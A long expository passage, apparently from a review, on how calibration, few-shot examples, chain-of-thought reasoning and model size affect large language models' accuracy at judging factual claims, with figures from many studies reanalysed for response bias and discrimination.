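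Contextual calibration, the remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed, estimates this bias without any labelled data. The experimenter keeps the examples but replaces the item to be judged with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label the same probability. The experimenter then divides each label's probability for the real item by its probability for the empty one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

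q(label) = [p(label | claim) / p(label | empty)] ÷ (the sum of this ratio over all labels)

In this invented example, the prompt has left the model with a bias towards "false".

| | "False" | "True" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the claim | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability for the empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| First divided by second | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The correction changes the verdict from "false" to "true", because the model gives "false" a probability of 60% for this claim but 70% when there is no claim at all. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to choosing "false" only when its probability is above 70%. It doesn't change the ranking of claims, so the AUC stays the same.

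With four examples, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. It helped much less with judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task closer to fact-checking. Accuracy there rose from 58.7% to 60.4% with four examples and fell slightly with eight. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a likely reason such tasks are harder to correct. If both sentences are "N/A", they match, so the model is biased towards the answer that one follows from the other, and the "empty" input is no longer neutral. The correction also needs the probability of each label, which users of ordinary chatbots cannot see.

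### Two methods from 2023 that taught a procedure

*Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims with a Hierarchical Step-by-Step Prompting* (Zhang and Gao, 2023) introduces hierarchical step-by-step (HiSS) prompting, which uses four worked examples to teach GPT-3.5 a way of checking news claims. Given the claim that Donald Trump has said he loves war, "including with nukes", the model splits it into a claim about war and a claim about nuclear war. It then writes questions about each part and outputs whether it is confident of the answer. If it isn't, a program searches Google for the question and adds to the prompt the top result that isn't from a fact-checking site. After the last question, the model labels the claim, in this case as "half-true".

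The team tested HiSS on 200 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, with three possible labels, and 1,251 from PolitiFact, with six. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Method | Snopes claims | PolitiFact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples with labels only | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| HiSS without search | 49.8 | not reported |
| HiSS with search | 53.9 | 37.5 |
| Best earlier supervised system | 52.0 | 29.5 |

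HiSS beat the best system trained on labelled claims by 1.9 points on one set and 8.0 on the other, an average of 4.95. Zhang and Gao averaged precision and recall over the labels before combining them, so these scores differ slightly from macro-F1 as defined earlier. On the PolitiFact claims, HiSS had an average precision of 46.8%, compared with 29.5% for the supervised system, and an average recall of 31.3%, compared with 29.6%. So HiSS was more often right when it used a label, but it found only slightly more of the claims that belonged under each one.

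Most of HiSS's gain over plain examples on the Snopes claims came from the search engine. Without it, HiSS scored 1.3 points more than a prompt with four examples that gave only labels, a difference that a few of the 200 claims could account for. Search added about four more points. Zhang and Gao tried between one and eight examples but didn't test a prompt without any, so their results don't show how much the plain examples added to an instruction.

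In *Interpretable Unified Language Checking*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a method called "fact prediction", in which GPT-3.5 wrote down a relevant fact before judging a claim. They gave it four worked examples of this step, two about factual accuracy and two about fairness, meaning stereotypes and hate speech. The model then summarised what was suspicious about a new claim and wrote a related fact from memory, without a search engine. A second prompt contained the claim, the fact and the question "Is it fair to say that?"

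On claims about climate and health, the average F1 score for spotting false claims rose from 51.6% with a zero-shot question to 70.7% with fact prediction. Adding example verdicts to the fact-prediction prompt lowered the score to 67.9%. The published scores and the number of claims are enough to estimate how many false claims the model labelled false, how many true claims it labelled false, and d', which measures how well it distinguished the two.

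| Prompt | Climate: false caught / true rejected | d' | Health: false caught / true rejected | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question | 40% / 11% | 1.0 | 42% / 6% | 1.3 |
| Fact first, mixed examples | 76% / 17% | 1.7 | 63% / 8% | 1.8 |
| The same, plus example verdicts | 70% / 12% | 1.7 | 55% / 7% | 1.6 |
| Fact-checking examples only, with verdicts | 75% / 16% | 1.7 | 64% / 8% | 1.8 |
| Fairness examples only, with verdicts | 53% / 8% | 1.5 | 48% / 4% | 1.7 |

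Fact prediction improved discrimination and also shifted the model toward answering "false". The examples seem to have prompted the model to write out information it already had. They probably didn't supply the missing knowledge, since even examples about stereotypes and hate speech raised d' on climate claims from 1.0 to 1.5. Some of the gain may come from clearer replies. Zhang and colleagues counted a claim as rejected only if the model gave an explicit "no", so a hedged reply to the zero-shot question counted as accepting the claim.

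The last two rows also give some evidence on whether examples should match the claim. Average F1 was 71.0% with fact-checking examples and 61.5% with fairness examples, but d' differed by only 0.2 on climate claims and 0.1 on health claims, and each value has a standard error of about 0.1. The matched examples mostly made the model reject claims more often. They also matched the task rather than the subject, so they are only indirect evidence about whether, say, a vaccine claim needs vaccine examples.

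*Robust Claim Verification Through Fact Detection* (Jafari and Allan, 2024) describes a later, related method in which the model extracts short facts from supplied evidence instead of recalling them from memory.

### Seven labels and a small trained model

A handful of examples may be too few to teach a model a fine-grained scale. Readers often take Shcharbakova and colleagues' results as evidence of this, because XLM-R, a model with 270 million parameters, easily beat much larger models at assigning the seven labels. The table gives macro-F1 on claims like those in the training data, claims from other fact-checking sites, and claims in languages absent from training.

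| Model | Familiar sites | Other sites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fully trained | 57.7% | 47.6% | 43.2% |
| XLM-R, only the final classifier trained | 51.4% | 40.8% | 41.3% |
| mT5 (580 million parameters), fully trained | 47.6% | 22.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), fine-tuned, claim only | 16.9% | 11.1% | 11.7% |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion), seven examples and evidence | 14.8% | 16.1% | 15.1% |

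However, the best large model, at 16.9%, had been fine-tuned rather than prompted with examples. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed. Further training therefore barely helped the large models, and it slightly lowered Mistral Nemo's score on familiar sites when the model had evidence. If a shortage of examples had been the main problem, fine-tuning should have helped much more.

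The fine-tuned models probably saw fewer claims than XLM-R, though. In a companion paper, *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (2025), the same team reports balancing the fine-tuning data across labels and languages. The rarest label has 576 claims, so a balanced selection without repeats could include at most about 4,000 of the 19,079 training claims.

The large models' scores are also suspiciously low, given that picking one of the seven labels at random would give a macro-F1 of about 12%. Badly formatted replies partly explain the low scores for Mistral Nemo, which failed to produce a valid label for 20% of the familiar-site claims after fine-tuning, but not for Qwen, which failed on 0.05%. The large models also ran in a compressed form and with some randomness in their replies, and they differ from XLM-R in architecture. XLM-R's results are surprising too, since training only its final classifier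 gave better scores than training all of mT5.

XLM-R may have learned the conventions of particular fact-checking sites. Its score fell by 10 points on claims from other sites in the same languages. Each site has its own rating scale and way of choosing claims, which a model can learn from thousands of labelled examples but not from seven. But XLM-R still scored 47.6% on the unfamiliar sites, so these conventions can't account for most of its lead.

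The study therefore shows that a small trained model can be much better at this task than a large one given seven examples, but it doesn't show that the number of examples is the reason. A fairer test would give one model increasing numbers of examples, which is now practical within a prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts with 100, 200 and 300 examples. Fine-tuning a large model can also work much better than it did here. In *AfrIFact* (2026), fine-tuning on a small training set raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on health claims in African languages by an average of 26%.

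### Whether newer models still need examples

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that examples help. The study asked 12 language models whether each of 1,590 statements was supported by an accompanying document. Adding nine examples to the prompt, three for each of three labels, improved every model's results except those of Qwen 2.5 32B, whose macro-F1 stayed at 81.2%. Macro-F1 rose from 78.1% to 84.8% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 85.4% to 88.7% for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that follows instructions well.

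Seo and colleagues suspect that examples helped because edge cases are hard to cover in an instruction, such as whether a document that gives a figure of 1000.3 supports a statement that gives it as 1000. The team removed the cases that its annotators found ambiguous, but many smaller decisions like this remain. Other sets of nine examples gave nearly the same scores, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. But the examples also included reasoning, and the zero-shot instruction came from another project, so the improvement may not be due entirely to adding examples.

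Adding two worked examples to the prompt had less welcome effects in *NumPert*, a study of numerical claims by Aarnes and Setty (2025). One example was a true claim and the other a false one, both with explanations. The models also received evidence with each claim. Aarnes and Setty made false versions of true claims by changing a number and writing it in words, for example turning "12" into "fifteen". The arrows show the change from no examples to two.

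| Model | True claims accepted | Altered claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3% → 91.6% | 68.5% → 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% → 86.5% | 73.2% → 68.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 82.7% → 85.0% | 83.6% → 70.9% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% → 77.7% | 86.4% → 84.0% |
| o3 | 75.8% → 75.8% | 85.0% → 85.5% |

The examples made the first three models more likely to answer "true", even though each label appeared once. Llama and Gemini also got worse at telling true claims from false ones, with d' falling from about 1.6 to 1.3 for Llama and from 1.9 to 1.6 for Gemini. GPT-5 and o3, which reason before answering, hardly changed.

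Aarnes and Setty also tried examples of altered claims. With these, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode rejected 86.9% of the altered claims, up from 82.6% with no examples, but accepted only 63.1% of the true ones, down from 71.5%. Its d' stayed at about 1.5, so the examples mainly made it more likely to reject claims, whether true or altered.

Results on related tasks are also mixed. *MuSciClaims* (2025) reports that examples helped every closed model tested to judge biology claims against figures from papers, with smaller benefits as the number of examples grew. In mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that examples added little or nothing for strong models.

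Examples can therefore still help models that follow instructions well, but less reliably than they helped GPT-3. These models rarely need examples to learn the output format, so examples are most likely to be worth including when the labels follow a convention that is hard to describe. The evidence comes mostly from tests that supplied a document, and from models released by 2025, so it is weak evidence on whether examples would help a newer model judge a claim from memory.

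Choosing examples to suit each claim might make them more useful. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) suggests doing this automatically, after three fixed examples mostly failed to help Llama models sort arguments for and against a topic. For fact-checking, the closest matches could contain relevant facts, but they could also reintroduce the label bias that Zhao and colleagues found. A search for past fact-checks about vaccines would probably return mostly false claims, and a model given those examples might reject an accurate claim about vaccines because most of the examples were labelled false. A test of this would need true and false claims on the same subject, and examples with balanced labels.

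## When written reasoning improves a verdict and when it does not

Fact prediction, in which GPT-3.5 wrote down a relevant fact before judging a claim, is a simple form of chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning before its answer. A user can ask for this in the prompt, typically with "think step by step". Developers now also train models to reason at length before they reply. Many of these models have a "thinking" setting that turns the reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

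### How writing first can help or harm

A language model writes its reply one word fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next. Written reasoning can therefore influence the verdict only if it comes before the verdict.

Written reasoning can help a model recall something it has learned. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but when reasoning was on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the team put the other kings from that list in the prompt.

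Some of the benefit of written reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on 1,000 SimpleQA questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for real reasoning. The extra text apparently gives the network more steps of computation to find the answer. However, when the model had many attempts at each question, the repeated sentence never matched real reasoning.

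A model can also use writing to split a claim into parts. In *An Empirical Study of Using ChatGPT for Fact Verification Task*, Chakraborty, Kulkarni and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge about 20,000 FEVER claims from memory, with three possible labels. It was right 52.0% of the time when asked only for a label, 53.0% when also asked for evidence, and 72.1% when it had to write five questions about the claim and answer them before judging it.

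Those five questions may have helped less than this suggests. On claims that were supported or refuted, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 85.6%, but a prompt from an earlier study that asked only for "true" or "false" scored 80.3%. Much of the gain could therefore have come from fewer "not enough information" verdicts.

Written reasoning may also have a third benefit, helping a model notice contradictions, but the evidence for this is weaker. One FEVER claim was that the film *Heaven Can Wait* came out after *Here Comes Mr. Jordan*. GPT-3.5 wrote that the films came out in 1943 and 1941, respectively, and then rejected the claim. Chakraborty and colleagues examined 200 of its errors and found that in 48% of them, it had handled all five questions correctly but still chosen the wrong verdict. Newer models can miss contradictions too. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), four models trusted sources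 with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off.

Reasoning can make a verdict worse when the model lacks the facts, because it may invent some and then rely on them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini's reasoning against web searches. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts, which explains part of this gap, but the researchers still found a gap when they compared attempts at the same question.

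*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes how such an error can grow. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b considered a few possible answers to one question and then declined to choose. At high effort, it wrote "maybe in 2005", added invented supporting details, said it was "fairly sure" and gave the wrong year. On SimpleQA, raising the effort from low to high increased this model's share of wrong answers by about 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. Longer reasoning had mainly made it answer more often. Similarly, o1-preview gave about twice as many verdicts on fact-checked claims as GPT-4o, at a similar selective accuracy.

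### Large gains on truthful answers

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, compared 15 ways of making a model's answers more truthful without retraining the whole model. Several of them were prompts. One asked for a chain of thought. Another was self-critique, in which the model answers, criticises its own answer and revises it. (The self-critique prompt that Wang and colleagues tested was different, because it had the model criticise the user's request.)

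The tests used TruthfulQA, the trivia collection TriviaQA, and a set of questions from HaluEval that tests whether models make things up. Each figure below is the change in points from the model's ordinary answers.

| Model and prompt | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chain of thought | +12.0 | +19.4 | +5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-critique | +3.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chain of thought | −0.6 | +29.5 | +16.0 |
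| Qwen2.5-7B, self-critique | +5.9 | +30.5 | +0.9 |

Chain of thought and self-critique seem to help Llama about equally on the same 200 TruthfulQA questions. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on them. The 12.0-point gain reported for chain of thought matches the rise from 61.0% to 73.0% in the 200-question run, so it seems to come from that run. Chain of thought looks much better only when this gain is compared with self-critique's 3.1 points on all 817 questions. Self-critique had gained 12.0 points on 100 questions, and the gain from chain of thought might also shrink on the full set.

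The self-critique results are hard to reconcile. On all 817 TruthfulQA questions, self-critique improved 68 answers and worsened 43, a net gain of 25. On 200 questions, the gain was 12.5 points, which is also 25 answers. Those 200 must be among the 817, so the other 617 would show no net gain. Choosing the 200 by chance is very unlikely to produce that split, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

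Sun also tested prompt variations on the 200 questions. Rewriting the answer without criticising it worked as well as self-critique. Answering first and explaining afterwards lowered the score by 1.5 points, which is consistent with reasoning helping only when it comes before the answer. A prompt for brief reasoning scored 75.0% with replies less than half as long as the ordinary ones, so the benefit of chain of thought doesn't come simply from longer answers.

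The study's main warnings concern measurement, and the clearest examples involve a small trained add-on that adjusts Llama's choice of words:

- **Choice of judge.** Another language model decides whether each answer is truthful and informative. One judge found that the add-on improved the score by 1 point. The same judge with reworded instructions found a loss of 3 points, and a different judge found a loss of 21.
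- **Contamination.** When 27% of the test questions overlapped with the training data, the add-on seemed to gain 7.5 points, compared with 1.0 after training on unrelated questions.
- **Noise.** Changing only the random seed moved scores by about 1.3 points in either direction. The loss of 0.6 points for Qwen is therefore no evidence of harm.

The study's figures are inconsistent on the first two points. The effect of rewording the judge's instructions is given as 7 points in the text, but in the table the score for Llama's ordinary answers rises from 59% to 83%. A second contamination experiment with the same 27% overlap showed a loss of 1.5 points instead of a gain. The warnings are still reasonable, but the study doesn't establish how large each effect is.

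The models answered open questions, so none of these scores measures how well they judge whether claims are true. One variation asked the model only to verify an answer. It scored 8.0% because the model replied yes or no, but the scoring required an informative answer.

### Mixed results on claims from Community Notes

Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *COMMUNITYFACT*, tested verdicts on claims drawn from Community Notes, the feature of X through which volunteers add context to misleading posts. X shows a note publicly once enough contributors with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful. The team took helpful notes written in 2025 and used GPT-5.5 to turn each note and its post into claims that make sense on their own. They labeled a claim false if the post asserts it and the note refutes it, and true if the note supports or asserts it.

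For example, one post said JPMorgan had disclosed $4.875 billion in silver losses in a regulatory filing on December 27, 2025. The note said no such filing existed. This produced one false claim about the December 27 filing and one true claim that the bank's December 8 filing did not mention silver.

The benchmark has 15,992 claims about politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. The newest claims in each language and subject form a test set of 3,578. Ten models received each claim with its date and had to reply "True" or "False". Some could also search the web, and in another test they received the links that the note's author had cited. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

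| Model | No thinking | Thinking | Web search | Search with the note's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 69.93 | – | – | – |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 63.74 | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM-22B | 59.23 | – | – | – |
| EuroLLM-9B | 46.46 | – | – | – |
| Ministral-8B | 36.74 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.68 | 61.15 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.83 | 58.92 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.01 | 66.97 | 78.13 | 77.46 |
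| Grok-4.3 | 53.85 | 71.58 | 83.80 | 85.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 38.09 | 54.81 | 75.59 | 77.07 |

Thinking lowered the scores of both Qwen3 models by about four points. The larger model's score fell in all ten combinations of language and subject, and the smaller model's fell in nine. Gemini's one-point fall may be noise, since a change of 1.48 points elsewhere in the study only just reached statistical significance. Thinking greatly improved the scores of Grok-4.3 and GPT-5-nano, with gains in every language and subject.

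About 11 of the 17 macro-F1 points that GPT-5-nano gained with thinking could have come just from varying its answers. The test set has 2,246 true claims and 1,332 false ones. A program that always answered "true" would have an F1 score of 0.771 for true claims and 0 for false ones, so its macro-F1 would be 38.6. GPT-5-nano scored 38.09 without thinking, which is what one would expect from a model that gave the same answer almost every time. Tossing a coin for each claim would score about 49, roughly 11 points higher.

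GPT-5-nano probably answered "false" most of the time. It scored 34.48 on the 134 Spanish finance claims, where always answering "true" would have scored 38.0. If it had answered mostly "true", it could have scored 34.48 only by rejecting about a dozen true claims and no false ones. A model that answered "false" at random about nine times in ten would get about the same score.

Response bias could explain even Grok-4.3's gain, although the model scored above chance without thinking. The next table describes two hypothetical models that distinguish true claims from false ones equally well, on a test set with equal numbers of each.

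| | False claims called false | True claims called false | d' | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias towards "false" | 95.5% | 69.0% | 1.2 | 53.8 |
| No bias | 72.6% | 27.4% | 1.2 | 71.6 |

These scores are almost exactly Grok's without and with thinking. Thinking may only have removed a bias, but a real improvement in discrimination could produce the same scores. Singh and colleagues report only macro-F1, which can't distinguish between these explanations. The same limitation applies to Qwen3's losses. Removing a strong bias would still be useful to users.

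Web search helped more reliably than thinking. The weakest model with search scored 75.59, higher than any model without it. The models searched in 2026 for claims made in 2025, so some of this advantage may come from finding the correction, or even the note itself, already online. Results also varied by subject and language. With search, GPT-5-nano scored 83.62 on Japanese finance claims but 59.45 on French ones, though each group had fewer than 130 claims.

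Adding the note's links raised the scores of Grok-4.3 and GPT-5-nano by another 1.5 to 2 points. With the links, both models cited many more of the websites that note authors use, while Gemini, which didn't improve, hardly cited them. The links may help partly because the labels come from the same notes, so a model that reads a note's sources is more likely to agree with its author.

Annotators independently checked 361 claims and agreed with 90.3% of the labels, so even a perfect judge of the facts would lose about ten points of accuracy. True claims often come from corrections and false ones from the posts being corrected, so their wording may differ. A model could use this difference to do fairly well without knowing the facts, as with the negated claims in FEVER.

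### A small model that needed training to reason

By contrast, the model in *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) had all the evidence it needed. It was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, and it had to decide whether a given document supported a claim. The table gives balanced accuracy on 29,300 examples. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

| Version of the model | Balanced accuracy |
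|---|---|
| Original model, direct answer | 55.7% |
| Original model, chain-of-thought prompt | 51.4% |
| Trained on answers only | 57.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and answers | 78.1% |

Asking the original small model to reason brought its score close to chance. Its reasoning was apparently too poor to be useful, since the document was in the prompt and missing facts can't explain the result. To train the model, the team had GPT-4o-mini write reasoning for thousands of examples and kept the 24,100 in which GPT-4o-mini's verdict matched the label. The trained model scored slightly higher than MiniCheck, a specialised checker with seven billion parameters, which scored 77.4%.

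Rewarding the model for correct verdicts worked less well than giving it written reasoning to imitate. The model scored 52.6% when trained only with rewards, and 74.2% when trained first on the written reasoning and then with rewards. The rewarded model tended to accept any claim that reused the document's wording.

The benefit of written reasoning is probably smaller than the 20.6-point advantage over answer-only training suggests. Thousands of labelled examples improved the answer-only version by less than two points, even though an older checker with about a third as many parameters scored 70.4%. On SciFact's claims, the answer-only version scored 21.7%, far below the 50% it would have got by always giving the same answer. That suggests a fault in its training or output, not just a lack of reasoning. Rao and colleagues tried only one chain-of-thought prompt, and another might have done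 less harm.

The trained model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. It accepted too many claims when the reasoning was very short and rejected too many when the reasoning was very long. Reasoning length may partly reflect how hard each claim was.

### Whether the facts must already be in the model

Reasoning may help only when the model has already learned the facts it needs, which would explain these mixed results. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the missing name or date. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in several wordings and from both directions, with and without thinking.

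In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't otherwise recall, but only about 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. The strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, so there was plenty for thinking to recover. But these facts were fairly prominent, and the models may have stored far fewer of those needed to judge a local political rumour.

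A chain-of-thought prompt wasn't an adequate substitute for this training. It made Gemma 3 models more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. Models that already reason also gain little from such a prompt. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by just over one point on two sets of questions.

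Zhao, Hooi and Ng give a mathematical reason why reasoning can't supply missing facts. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, M the trained model, and R its final reply. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Without outside sources, anything the reply contains about the answer must come from the question or the model, so

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

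However long the model reasons, its reply can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. If the answer is equally likely to be any of m possibilities, this leads to a minimum error rate:

P(wrong) ≥ 1 − [I(A; M | c) + log 2] / log m

For a model that knows nothing about a question with 1,000 possible answers, the error rate must be at least 90%. With only two possible answers, true and false, the lower bound from this formula is never above zero, so it sets no minimum error rate for verdicts. The formula also doesn't account for whether a model makes good use of what it knows. The small Gemma model had the relevant document and still did worse when it reasoned.

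The explanation fits some of the results for individual models. Qwen3-14B answered only 4.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly without thinking and 3.4% with it, which suggests that it had little relevant knowledge to recover. Thinking also lowered its score on the Community Notes claims. But thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's SimpleQA score from 12.6% to 22.4% without improving its verdicts on those claims. DeVerna and colleagues also found that reasoning did little to improve verdicts on PolitiFact claims.

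The age of the claims may explain part of this difference. The Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out around mid-2025, before the events behind many of the test claims, so they may have had no relevant facts to recall when reasoning. Grok-4.3, which improved by almost 18 points, came out in 2026 and could have learned about some of those events. GPT-5-nano also came out in 2025 and improved, but much of its gain could have come from varying its answers. This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on five models, and nobody checked which facts each had learned.

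A model also has less to recall when it judges a claim, because the claim already contains the proposed answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed its usual direction, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club. This disadvantage disappeared or was much smaller in multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to recognise the answer. Some recall failures that thinking repairs may therefore never arise when a model judges a claim.

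To test this explanation directly, researchers could first check whether a model has stored the facts behind each claim, then compare its verdicts with thinking on and off. If the explanation is right, thinking should raise d' mainly on claims whose facts the model has stored. On other claims, it should change only how often the model answers "false".

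## How accuracy changes with model size

In the best-known result on model size and truthfulness, from 2021, larger models were generally less truthful. Yet larger models store more facts, so they should judge more claims correctly if reasoning mainly helps a model use facts it has already stored.

### Why larger models once scored as less truthful

Lin and colleagues tested four families of models, each in several sizes, on the TruthfulQA questions. In most families, the largest model was the least truthful. GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, answered 43.6% of the questions truthfully, while GPT-J, a model in the same family with six billion parameters, answered 26.8% truthfully.

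Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a model trained to predict text learns what people tend to write, including their common mistakes. If people often write that a penny dropped from the Empire State Building could kill someone, a larger model is more likely to give that false answer because it predicts text better. The smallest GPT-3 replied that the penny would fall to the ground, but the largest replied, "You would be killed." The team calls such answers imitative falsehoods. Better prediction should reduce ordinary errors, such as GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123.

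However, a model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little. The last column of the table below gives the share of informative answers that were also truthful, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Truthful share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 54.3% | 10.3% | 19% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 90.0% | 18.2% | 20% |
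| GPT-3, 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The larger models gave more answers that were both truthful and informative. They scored lower on truthfulness because they gave far fewer empty answers, and their informative answers were right about as often as those of the small models. Users would still have received false answers to 73% of the questions from GPT-J and 56% from GPT-Neo. Empty answers also don't explain the whole result, because GPT-J scored 12 points below GPT-Neo in a multiple-choice version, where a model couldn't avoid the question. However, no model did significantly better than guessing in that version.

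The way the team chose questions lowered the largest GPT-3's score. They tested draft questions on it and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. On these untested questions, the largest GPT-3 had an average truth score of 0.284 out of 1, slightly above the next size down (0.258) but well below the smallest (0.378). The selection therefore explains why the largest model came last, but not why scores generally fell as models got larger. GPT-J also did worse than GPT-Neo, and the team hadn't selected questions against either. When the team changed a few words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family.

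### How the trend reversed

Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, a GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. At the largest sizes, multiple-choice scores stopped declining and rose slowly with size. Extending the trend in a straight line, they calculated that an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, compared with 95% for people. They correctly expected faster progress in practice.

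The Gopher models give a cleaner comparison of sizes than most families because DeepMind trained them on the same dataset and the same number of word fragments. With the answer options in the prompt, accuracy was 21.7% at 1.4 billion parameters, 23.0% at 7.1 billion and 29.5% at 280 billion.

Similar reversals happened on other tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. When other researchers tested Google's PaLM, which has up to 540 billion parameters, performance began to improve again on seven of the 11 winning tasks.

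One of those seven matters for fact-checking because it involves negation. Models had to complete sentences such as "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models scored about 50%, and many model families fell below that as they grew. A model that overlooks the "not" will get more of these questions wrong as it learns more about beagles. The largest PaLM recovered only slightly and still scored below the smallest. A model with the same weakness would reject true negated claims and accept false ones.

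*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Scores also seemed to improve with size in base models, which have only been pretrained.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) gives scores for eleven small models on 617 of the questions. Guessing would score about 26%.

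| Family | Up to 1 billion | 1.5 to 4 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 12 to 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 22.4% (0.5B) | 42.9% (1.5B), 59.0% (3B) | 69.2% (7B) | 78.5% (14B) |
| Llama 3 | 24.8% (1B) | 41.6% (3B) | 50.7% (8B) | – |
| Gemma 3 | 23.7% (1B) | 41.2% (4B) | – | 67.1% (12B) |

Accuracy rises with size in every family. But Qwen2.5-7B, which has a fortieth as many parameters as the largest Gopher, scored more than twice as high. The two tests weren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that changes in training between 2021 and 2024 mattered more than size.

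High scores on the multiple-choice version call for some caution. In the copy that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing, but shuffling doesn't fix another flaw, identified in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025). A simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. One clue is that several wrong options may be paraphrases of each other, so the odd one out is likely to be right.

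The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers only two options. They doubt that models had been using such clues, partly because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with more. That is weak evidence, since guessing also works better with two options. Models also performed very similarly on the old and new versions, which is more reassuring. However, the questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen the answers in training.

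### Why rare facts need larger models

Most claims that fact-checkers examine, like Kitzhaber's about Oregon's trade, depend on facts that few documents mention and aren't popular misconceptions. Such a fact appears only a few times in a model's training data, so the model has little chance to learn it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention the people, places or things in a question and its answer. Models were more accurate on questions with more of these documents, and the study found evidence that the documents caused the difference. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer the rarest questions competitively.

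Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, offer a possible explanation. A network has to store more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the stored facts overlap and interfere with each other. It can recall a fact only if the fact's signal is stronger than this interference. Frequent facts have a stronger signal. If N is the number of dimensions available for facts, the interference is roughly proportional to 1/√N. In the simplest version, where signal strength is proportional to frequency, a fact that appears a tenth as often needs 100 times as many dimensions. The team uses this account to motivate an equation, not to prove it:

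quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on a topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The S-shaped function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

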